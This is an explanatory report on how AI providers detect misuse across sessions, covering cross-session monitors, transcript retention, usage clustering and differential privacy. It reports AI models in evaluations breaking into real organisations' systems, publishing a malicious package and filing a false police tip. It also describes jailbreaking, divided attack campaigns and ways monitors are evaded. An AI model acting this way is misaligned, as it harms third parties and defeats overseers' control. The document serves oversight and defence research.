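Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts first list the capabilities that each type of attack requires, such as a form that captures passwords. After every session, a language model reads the agent's outputs and marks which of these capabilities the agent supplied. Magnet adds these to the user's checklist and flags the user when the checklist covers a large enough share of those required for any one type of attack.

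A checklist makes harmful knowledge easier to add up, because a capability obtained twice counts only once and unrelated capabilities don't count towards the same attack. Magnet also doesn't use the user's prompts, so it doesn't depend on the reasons people give for their requests.

The researchers compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 user histories, made from simulated attacks and real ChatGPT conversations. One judged each session separately. The other, a compression monitor, kept only the 20 messages from a user's history that most resembled known attacks and judged them together. All three used the same language model. The published percentages correspond exactly to a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, which gives these counts:

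| Monitor | Attacks caught | Recall | Harmless histories flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 75 | 44.6% | 3 | 1.8% |
| Compression | 121 | 72.0% | 7 | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | 6 | 3.6% |

Monitors that looked across sessions caught many more attacks, though their higher false-positive rates may explain part of the gain. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compression monitor, too few to show that a checklist is better in general.

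A second test gives a better reason to prefer the checklist. The researchers padded 100 attack histories with repeated material, which can crowd other evidence out of a memory with only 20 places. At the highest level of repetition, the compression monitor's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. The compression monitor's results rose and fell at lower levels, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop makes sense because a short summary has to leave things out before anybody knows which of them will matter.

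Magnet needs much less storage than most alternatives because the provider can delete a session's text once the model has read it, keeping only a list of yes-or-no answers attached to a user ID. These answers seem to be enough to flag the attacks that the experts have listed. They aren't enough to check a flag, because a reviewer would see that the user had obtained four of five capabilities but not the responses that supplied them. If the experts later added a new type of attack, they could not search deleted sessions for capabilities that weren't on the original list.

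The checklist also only grows, so harmless users accumulate marks over time. Suppose an attack requires five capabilities, Magnet flags anyone with four, and each ordinary session has a 1% chance of adding each capability to the user's checklist, independently of the others. The share of harmless users with at least four would rise from 0.04% after 10 sessions to about 40% after 100. A provider would need to let old marks expire or require more evidence from heavy users, but letting marks expire would also help a patient attacker.

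Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, and half of their histories were attacks. If one user in 10,000 were attacking, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.2%. They also assumed that an attacker uses only one user ID. They suggest linking the accounts of attackers who use several by payment details, devices or internet addresses, but they haven't tested this.

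### Linking accounts by what they ask

Brown and colleagues link sessions by content, without needing to know who the users are. Their system first gives each request an ordinary suspicion score. It then embeds the request with its context and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a second monitor reads the group's most suspicious excerpts together and decides whether to refuse the request. Such grouping is also useful for studying trends, but this system uses it to stop requests while a campaign is still under way.

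The researchers built simulated campaigns in which an AI system divided hacking exercises among agents that each saw only their own part. They mixed these with harmless traces of coding and web-browsing agents. In the main tests, they compared their system with a standard monitor that used the same language model but read one context at a time. A campaign counted as caught if a monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and the false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which it refused any request.

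| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts raised recall by about 11 percentage points in the larger test, and it could also catch attacks about 30% earlier. The standard monitor still caught over half the campaigns, so some pieces evidently looked suspicious by themselves. In a separate test on particularly hard exercises, a standard monitor caught only about 20% of the divided attacks at a modest false-positive rate.

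Detection became harder with more harmless traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new system had to refuse requests in 4.3% of harmless conversations to reach 85% recall, compared with 9% for the standard monitor. Real traffic might contain a million harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the groups would then contain far more harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones.

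Six people with full access to the system's internal scores spent two months and used 1,159 user IDs trying to defeat it. They found that pieces of one campaign could end up in neighbouring groups, so the final version considers several related groups at once. They also found that the system caught ordinary jailbreak attempts more often as related activity built up across sessions, because people who find a promising approach tend to try variations of it from several accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

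The system must store an embedding for each group, along with suspicion scores, session identifiers and shortened text from suspicious requests. The embeddings are enough to find related sessions, but the second monitor needs the text to determine whether they form an attack, and the researchers didn't test a version without the text. Magnet has nearly the opposite requirements, since it can discard the text but needs a record of which user each session came from. A provider that deletes all content immediately could therefore run something like Magnet if it kept the checklists, but could not run the embedding-based system as designed.

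Even at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a provider handling 10 million conversations a day would interrupt about 147,000 harmless ones. It could avoid most of those interruptions by using the groups to choose cases for a slower review instead of refusing requests automatically, but it would then have to keep the text until the review was finished.

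## Short retention and late discovery

A provider can link a new session to earlier ones only if it still has some record of them. If the retention window is shorter than a campaign, the provider never holds the whole campaign at once. It can often solve this problem by keeping a little information from each session. That helps less when nobody learns what to look for until after the relevant transcripts have been deleted, because nobody knows in advance which information will matter.

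### Campaigns that outlast the window

Suppose a campaign consists of ten sessions spread evenly over 90 days, one every nine days. A provider that deletes transcripts after 30 days holds those of three or four sessions at a time. More generally, if k sessions are spread evenly over D days, a shorter retention window of W days holds about kW/D of them.

How much this matters depends on how many sessions the monitor has to analyse together. If it needs three, the 30-day window doesn't hinder detection. If it needs five, it will never detect the campaign. Five sessions span four nine-day gaps, so the provider would need a window of just over 36 days. Real campaigns are probably less regular, and the monitor could detect one that had five sessions in a single busy week.

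The loss is less abrupt when weak evidence builds up gradually. In the earlier example of a 25-session campaign, a monitor that added up all 25 suspicion scores caught 57% of campaigns while flagging 1% of harmless users. If the campaign lasts 90 days and the monitor has to evaluate each 30-day batch separately, it catches about 28% of campaigns while still flagging 1% of harmless users over the whole 90 days.

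The provider could avoid that loss by deleting the text after 30 days but keeping each session's score for 90. The total would be the same as before, and recall would return to 57%. However, a reviewer checking the flag could read only the last 30 days of sessions.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models took effect on 9 June 2026. The first models covered were Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected customers, and Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with more safeguards. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats. The rule applied to organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. An organisation that buys directly from Anthropic can turn on retention for the workspaces that use these models and keep ZDR for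 the rest.

Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic also mentions larger operations, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. A 30-day window is better suited to detecting the jailbreaking, because software can send hundreds of prompts in a few hours, while an espionage campaign can go on for months.

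By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and every access goes into a log they cannot alter. Eligible customers can manage their own encryption keys. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

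Forrester's analysis *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) says that the rule overrode any zero-retention terms a business customer had already negotiated, and that customers could not opt out if they wanted to use the models. It also notes that the 30 days match a period in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and warns of "potential government visibility". The match is weak evidence of this, since the order concerns access to models before their release, not customers' prompts. But a court or government agency could demand stored text, which it could not get from a provider that had already deleted it. Anthropic has since changed the rule through its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

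The 30-day rule also did not cover most of Anthropic's models. A threat intelligence report from Anthropic (2026) describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Nearly all of it involved the less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, partly because Fable 5 came out only in June. Still, an organisation with ZDR could have used any of those older models without the rule applying.

### The delay before anyone searches

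Security teams call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. The equivalent delay for an AI provider runs from the harmful session until someone knows enough to search for it. If F(t) is the share of incidents with a delay of at most t days, a provider that keeps records for W days can search for a share F(W) of them. Extending retention from 30 to 90 days increases that share by F(90) − F(30).

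An exception for flagged text adds a little. If q is the share of late-discovered incidents that the monitor had flagged at the time, the searchable share becomes

F(W) + (1 − F(W))q

If 60% of incidents come to light within 30 days and q is 10%, the exception raises the searchable share from 60% to 64%. Using the monitor's average recall for q would be a mistake, because people usually discover flagged incidents early.

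Even when a campaign is discovered within the retention window, its earliest records may already have been deleted. If somebody reports the ten-session campaign ten days after it ends, a provider with a 30-day window has records of only the last 20 days of the campaign, which contain two or three sessions. These may be enough to confirm the harm but not to show how it began or whom it affected first.

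A provider that deletes early also has trouble estimating F. Suppose that, out of 100 incidents, 50 would come to light within 30 days and 50 later. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days and finds incidents only by searching its records, it will find at most the first 50. Every incident it knows about will then have come to light within 30 days, which wrongly suggests that a longer window would be pointless. For a fairer estimate, it needs outside reports or some traffic that it keeps for longer.

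### Incidents that surfaced months later

Anthropic's tests of its own models provide some evidence of this kind, because the company had kept the transcripts for many months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests two days later for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude had been instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The earliest break-in was in April.

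About three months passed before Anthropic had a reason to look for the incidents, and it then found them in a day. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. None of the three victim organisations raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion.

The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. thezvi makes a similar point against Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would detect seriously misbehaving models. Casar also cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had seen its models' unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody had escalated it. The team had not recognised the significance of what it saw.

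Anthropic's first search, in July, missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The set included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after the July search, it could not have corrected the mistake.

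The false police tip was a smaller incident. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic may have discovered the tip earlier, so the discovery delay was at most 81 days.

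The police then found the tip, marked as spam, in the website's records. They had kept the evidence long enough but had no reason to look for it until Anthropic contacted them. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed the wrongful submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action. It described the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

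The table shows what a 30-day window would have preserved. The June case is one of the three incidents Anthropic found in July, and its date comes from Casar's letter.

| Incident | Delay | Text left under a 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a test in January, found in August | 6 to 8 months | None |
| Break-in during a test in April, found in July | 12 to 16 weeks | None |
| Break-in during a test in June, found in July | 3 to 7 weeks | All, if it happened in about the last week of June |
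| False police tip in July, reported to police in October | At most 81 days | All, if Anthropic found it by 17 August |
| Contractor traffic without biological classifiers, May 2025 to April 2026 | Up to 11 months | At most about 9% |

These five cases show that discovery can be delayed by several months even when a company runs the tests itself and can read all of the transcripts. They do not provide an estimate of F(30) for customers' traffic, because they all come from one company that chose to publish them, and none involves misuse by a business customer. Incidents with even longer delays may also still be undiscovered.

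### Going back to 133 million exchanges

The contractor traffic is the clearest example of how an exception for flagged text can fail. Anthropic logged no flags for it, so a rule that kept only flagged text would have preserved none of it. If traffic was steady, about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges would have remained under a 30-day retention window when the gap closed in April 2026, and none a month later.

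Anthropic still had the transcripts and, The Next Web reports, used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message a person had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers from it. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

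The sample of 30 leaves a good deal of doubt about whether any of the 378 red-teaming transcripts were real misuse. If as many as 34 had been, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about 5% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, so the label "red-teaming" does not rule out misuse. As long as the company keeps the transcripts, it can read the other 348.

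The review also led Anthropic to raise an earlier risk rating. Its February risk report, published while the gap was still open, rated the risk from its models as very low. Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as low, and thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

A short retention window would have been more useful for another problem on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an API key (a code that gives software access to a model) and used models outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two weeks, so a 30-day window would have covered that whole period. The access route had been open for several weeks, so the same window might have missed the earliest use of other models.

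### Why overall results barely show the loss

A provider that shortened its retention window might see almost no change in the number of misuse cases it confirms. Suppose it confirms 1,000 cases a quarter, finds 5% of them only by searching old transcripts, and needs text more than 30 days old for half of those. Cutting a long window to 30 days would reduce the total to 975. Chance alone can easily move such a total by 30 from one quarter to the next, so the provider could conclude that early deletion had not hurt detection, even though the 25 lost cases might include the longest and most carefully hidden campaigns.

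The same problem affects attempts to judge rules on phone records by the police's clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solve. Investigators solve many crimes without old phone records, and changes in staffing or in the mix of crimes can also move the rate. The rate can therefore stay steady even if the few investigations that depend on such records are seriously harmed. But if nothing else has changed to offset the loss, a steady rate does limit how many such investigations there can be.

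An AI provider would learn more by counting the investigations in which staff looked for a transcript that the company had already deleted. It could also record how serious each case was and how much longer the company would have had to keep the transcript for staff to find it. This count would still leave out incidents that nobody thought to investigate.

### What can outlive the text

Providers can delete the text and keep something smaller. What they keep determines which questions they can answer later.

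| Record kept | Question it can answer | Question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor scores | Has suspicion about this account built up over months? | Did anyone cause a harm that the monitor was not looking for? |
| Fingerprints | Did anyone send something similar to this newly discovered attack? | Was a near match really an attack? |
| Extracted facts, such as web addresses | Did any test reach the public internet? | What did the model do there, and why? |
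| Case notes | What did investigators conclude at the time? | Were they right? |

Scores would not have helped with the contractor traffic, because the classifiers never ran. Even where scores exist, a better monitor can correct them only by rereading the original text. Fingerprints are more flexible, since a provider can compare them with attacks discovered later. But without the text, a reviewer can't tell the correct matches from the false ones.

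Anthropic's second search shows how useful extracted facts would be without the full transcripts. If the company had kept only a list of the addresses in each transcript, it could still have run the first pass, but it would have had 9.2 million candidates and no text to narrow them down with. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million candidates. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests, which could have provided similar facts without relying on the transcripts.

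If investigators keep only case notes, they have an explanation of an incident but can't check it. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, because Claude's reasoning kept treating the real internet as part of a simulation. Its staff later reran the models from points within the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. They focused particularly on Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

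By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Without the transcripts, it would have had only the July explanation.

Anthropic also used the transcripts to test newer monitors. Its live blocking monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but the offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic could not have found this weakness from a stored score or a short note.

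A company can keep transcripts of its own tests for years without holding more customer data. It could delete most customer text after 30 days but keep a random 1% for a year. If somebody discovered a new kind of harm six months later, the company could search that sample to estimate how common the harm had been, although it would have lost the text of about 99% of the cases.

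## Clusters, counts and differential privacy

A provider can also have software summarise its transcripts in bulk and show people only what each group of users asked for, how large the group is and whether it is growing. These aggregate signals usually reveal much less about any one person than a redacted transcript does. They can also expose kinds of harm nobody was looking for, if enough people are involved.

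### How Clio groups transcripts

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. The company renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

In Clio, a small model first reads each transcript and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. Tamkin and colleagues call these answers facets. Software then turns each description of what the user wanted into an embedding and groups similar ones using k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters. A larger model reads 50 descriptions from each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence summary for the cluster. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

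Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The small model and the model that writes the summaries both have instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Clio then drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, another model reads the summaries and removes any that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. In a test on 5,000 conversations, this last model found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the cluster summaries.

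A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, the provider with 10 million transcripts a day could process all of them for about $4,900 a day, so cost alone needn't be a reason to sample.

### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations, spread evenly over 15 languages and covering 20 known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic. On a second set covering 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute some of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid discussing these topics, which affected both Clio's descriptions and the test conversations. Some of the harmful topics also overlapped.

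In both tests, the researchers gave Clio the list of broad topics and had it assign its own small clusters to them. The percentages therefore measure how well Clio sorts conversations into known topics, and are weak evidence of whether it would notice a new one. When Clio had to find the broad topics itself, the researchers judged the results sensible but did not score them.

Staff also compared Clio's descriptions of 200 real conversations with the originals and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. Most errors occurred when a long conversation covered several subjects and the description left some out. In those cases the model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which is better for a safety team than omitting them.

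### A spam network and some blind spots

In September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write keywords for search-engine spam. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of its Clio system, reports that no single conversation broke the company's rules. Plenty of people ask for keywords for their own websites. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reports that the accounts worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past the normal filters, but stood out as an isolated cluster on Clio's map of topics. Anthropic's trust and safety team then investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them.

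Clio also exposed a group of accounts that used one elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others that resold access to Claude.

A provider can also use clusters to check its existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning 500,000 conversations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed showed where to look for mistakes.

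The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked Claude to translate it. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct in this comparison, although they had checked them against human ratings on only 200 conversations, where the rank correlation was 0.84.

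A cluster's average score reveals almost nothing about its most extreme conversation. If 999 conversations score 1 and one scores 5, the average is 1.004. Anthropic left clusters with averages below 1.75 off its published chart to make the chart easier to read. A cluster containing only ones and fives would reach 1.75 only if nearly 19% of its conversations scored 5.

### Research runs and safety runs

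When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts and, where the rules allow, read the conversations. In 2024, Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone. It also excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). Clio's record against coordinated misuse therefore comes from clusters, account links and stored text used together.

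Runs done for research keep all the protections. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the first such runs for outside researchers, from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic applied them to about 250,000 consumer conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

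Some clusters described misuse, such as people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic shared most of these with the researchers and passes such findings to its safety team in aggregate form. It withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study.

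The appendix advises researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is. If asked what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will usually name something, even when nothing did. The instructions for naming clusters also favour descriptions that suggest harm, because Anthropic would rather see a false alarm than miss a real problem. Ordinary legal guidance can end up under the label "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a topic can appear to shrink just because the software split it in two. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure rates.

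The outside researchers could not read the conversations behind a suspicious label to check it. They had first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

### One attacker or 24,000 accounts

Suppose a provider publishes only clusters with at least 50 accounts, and one person uses a single account to ask 200 questions about poisoning someone. As in the earlier poison example, a monitor reading a random 1% of transcripts would have an 84% chance of flagging at least one. A cluster of this person's questions would never be published, even if the provider analysed every transcript, because it contains only one account. K-means might instead put the questions in a large cluster of chemistry homework, whose title would describe the homework.

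The same minimum protects someone who asks 200 questions about a rare illness. The software counts accounts regardless of what their owners intend, so it cannot expose the poisoner without also exposing the patient. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

Some of the most worrying cases involve very few people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu viruses with enhanced pandemic potential. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. Both projects could have had legitimate purposes, and an investigator would need the details to judge them.

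Mass campaigns are much easier to see in aggregate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A random 0.1% sample would still contain about 16,000 of those exchanges:

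| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Expected in a 0.1% sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 150 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 3,400 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 13,000 |

Many of the prompts looked harmless individually. One type was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The campaign became obvious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

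The sample would be much worse at identifying the accounts. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If all had been equally active, a 0.1% sample would include at least one exchange from only about 49% of them.

The smallest campaign, DeepSeek's, might not form a visible cluster. DeepSeek used Claude for at least three kinds of task. If its 150 sampled exchanges were split evenly among them, each cluster would have 50, or fewer after Clio combined exchanges from the same conversation. Anthropic doesn't credit Clio with finding any of the three campaigns. Anthropic traced them to the companies mainly through metadata, such as network addresses.

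In a later campaign, the Chinese company Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days, and Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one part of the operation. A campaign with that many accounts could meet a minimum of 50 accounts but not one of 500. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums for research data "substantially", after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Higher minimums would hide more mid-sized campaigns from outside researchers, but not from Anthropic's safety staff, whose runs have no minimum.

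### A mathematical limit on detection

Minimum sizes don't guarantee privacy. Suppose a published cluster contains one conversation from each of 100 users, and the provider reports that 70 users showed low frustration and 29 medium, but hides the "high" category because it is too small. Anyone can work out that the remaining user was highly frustrated.

The Imperial College testers had two weeks to identify a user from the 2026 research data and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic patient chats they targeted. Anthropic considers this kind of attack on the real system possible but impractical. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that the audit rules it out, and argue for formal guarantees.

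Differential privacy provides one. The provider adds random noise so that any published result is almost as likely with a given person's data as without it. Let x be a dataset, x′ the same dataset plus one account, and M the process that produces the release. The release is ε-differentially private per account if, for every possible event E,

Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x) ∈ E]

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, adding one account can make any event at most 2.72 times as likely.

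Suppose an investigator applies a test to the release that raises an alarm if the release suggests a particular attacker is present. Let E be the set of releases that trigger the alarm. The left side of the formula is then the test's recall, the probability of an alarm when the attacker is present. The probability on the right is the false-positive rate, the probability of an alarm when the attacker is absent. Recall is therefore at most e^ε times the false-positive rate.

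For k attacking accounts, the investigator can add them to the dataset one at a time. Each addition multiplies the limit by e^ε, which gives:

recall ≤ e^(kε) × false-positive rate

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limits are:

| Attacking accounts | Highest possible recall |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 7 | no limit from this formula |

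At seven accounts, the formula gives 110%, which rules nothing out. (Applying the definition to the event "no alarm" still rules out perfect recall, but only sets a limit of 99.9%.)

More computing power, a better model or outside information cannot raise these limits, because the definition of differential privacy covers every event and therefore every test that uses the release. The only ways to catch a lone attacker more often are to accept more false alarms, publish with a larger ε or look at something other than the release.

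The formula gives a ceiling, and real recall can be far below it. In the best case for the investigator, the provider publishes a noisy count of accounts in a category that no harmless user enters. With the standard noise for ε = 1, a test on that count catches five attackers 15% of the time, which is exactly the ceiling, and ten attackers about 99% of the time. If about 1,000 harmless accounts also fall into the category, and their number varies randomly by about 32 from week to week, the test catches five attackers only about 0.17% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. Nearly all of that loss comes from the variation in the number of harmless accounts, which would hide the attackers even if the provider added no noise.

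Repeated releases raise the limit for one attacker, but they reduce every regular user's privacy by the same amount. If the provider publishes four weekly releases with ε = 1 each and the same account appears in all of them, the combined ε is 4 and the limit rises from 0.27% to about 5.5%.

### What privacy cost Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania* at Google as a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It groups conversations with a private version of k-means, adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model summarises each cluster from its top keywords, without seeing any conversations.

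Each stage uses up some of the privacy guarantee, and the values of ε add up. The researchers ran Urania on public chatbot conversations and compared its output with that of a simplified Clio. The totals here include 1 for building the keyword list:

| Total ε | Share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania captured | How often a model judge preferred Urania's summary |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
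| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |
| No privacy noise | 91% | not reported |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering step systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but couldn't tell which.

The judges' preference for the private summaries is poor evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 when a model scored them separately from 1 to 5. The private summaries could also be badly wrong. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio labelled the conversation as Russian language support, but Urania labelled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because its fixed list had no keyword for Russian.

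A new kind of misuse could disappear in the same way. Urania's private methods for building the keyword list keep only words that many conversations share, so a harm involving a handful of people is unlikely to get its own keyword. Its conversations would then appear under a more general topic, if at all.

Urania's formal guarantee is much looser than the example with ε = 1. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even its strictest setting allows a recall of up to about 15% for a single conversation, and the other settings impose no useful limit. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each account, so it weakens quickly for someone with many conversations. Protecting whole accounts would require more noise or a cap on how many conversations each account contributes.

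In practice, a single conversation was still hard to detect. Liu and colleagues ran both systems repeatedly on 100 invented conversations, with a sensitive medical one present in half of the runs, and used a simple detector to test whether the summaries revealed its presence. For Urania with ε = 21, the detector ranked a run with the conversation above a run without it 53% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was only 58% for the simplified Clio, which has no formal guarantee, so a stronger detector might do better against either system.

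Later research uses Urania as a baseline. *SHIP* (2026), which tests a newer private method against it, says existing methods mostly publish counts for one attribute at a time. From such counts, a provider could learn how many users asked for a login page and how many asked for software to send bulk email, but not how many asked for both.

### Deciding where to look

Aggregates are most useful for choosing what to inspect more closely. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to politics and voting, then ran Clio on them. Many clusters were harmless, such as requests to explain the political system. For others, staff ran Clio again on a narrower set, read a limited number of conversations and, in some cases, removed accounts. Most of the activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.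 In October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, Anthropic also used Clio to look for risks that testing had missed.

Counts can also show how use changes over time without anyone reading the content. Google has used Urania to compare viral trends in AI image-making with educational and commercial uses, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). The images sometimes show users or their families, and Google restricts access to them particularly tightly. A sudden shift in use can also be a useful lead for a safety team. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A count by model would show this shift if the provider had already grouped the campaign's prompts into a cluster.

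If the provider still has the transcripts and a linking key, it can trace such a lead to the accounts involved and check whether they are doing anything wrong. If it has kept only the cluster's title and size, it can build a classifier for similar requests in future, but it cannot tell which accounts made the earlier ones.

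## Detection without content in messaging and payments

Anthropic relied mainly on metadata, such as network addresses, when it traced the distillation campaigns to three Chinese companies. Such metadata is a content-blind signal, meaning evidence that can be used without reading content. Messaging and payment companies have used these signals for years, because encryption keeps many messaging companies from reading messages and payment records contain little text.

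### What an account reveals

Suppose a scam operation opens 500 accounts on a messaging app and uses them to offer easy work to 100,000 strangers. The messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the devices of the sender and the recipient can read them. Companies could still notice several things, each of which may have an innocent explanation:

| Signal | What a company could notice | Innocent explanation |
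|---|---|---|
| Registration details | A few devices opened all 500 accounts | An employer is setting up staff phones |
| Volume and timing | A new account sends 200 messages in an hour | A school is announcing a closure |
| Contact network | The recipients have no contacts in common and rarely reply | A small business is looking for customers |
| Payment traces | Many people send money to one account | The account belongs to a popular shop |
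| User reports | Recipients mark the messages as a scam | Someone is making false complaints |

User reports count as content-blind, even though a report usually shows the company the message. The company needs no access of its own and sees the message only when somebody chooses to share it.

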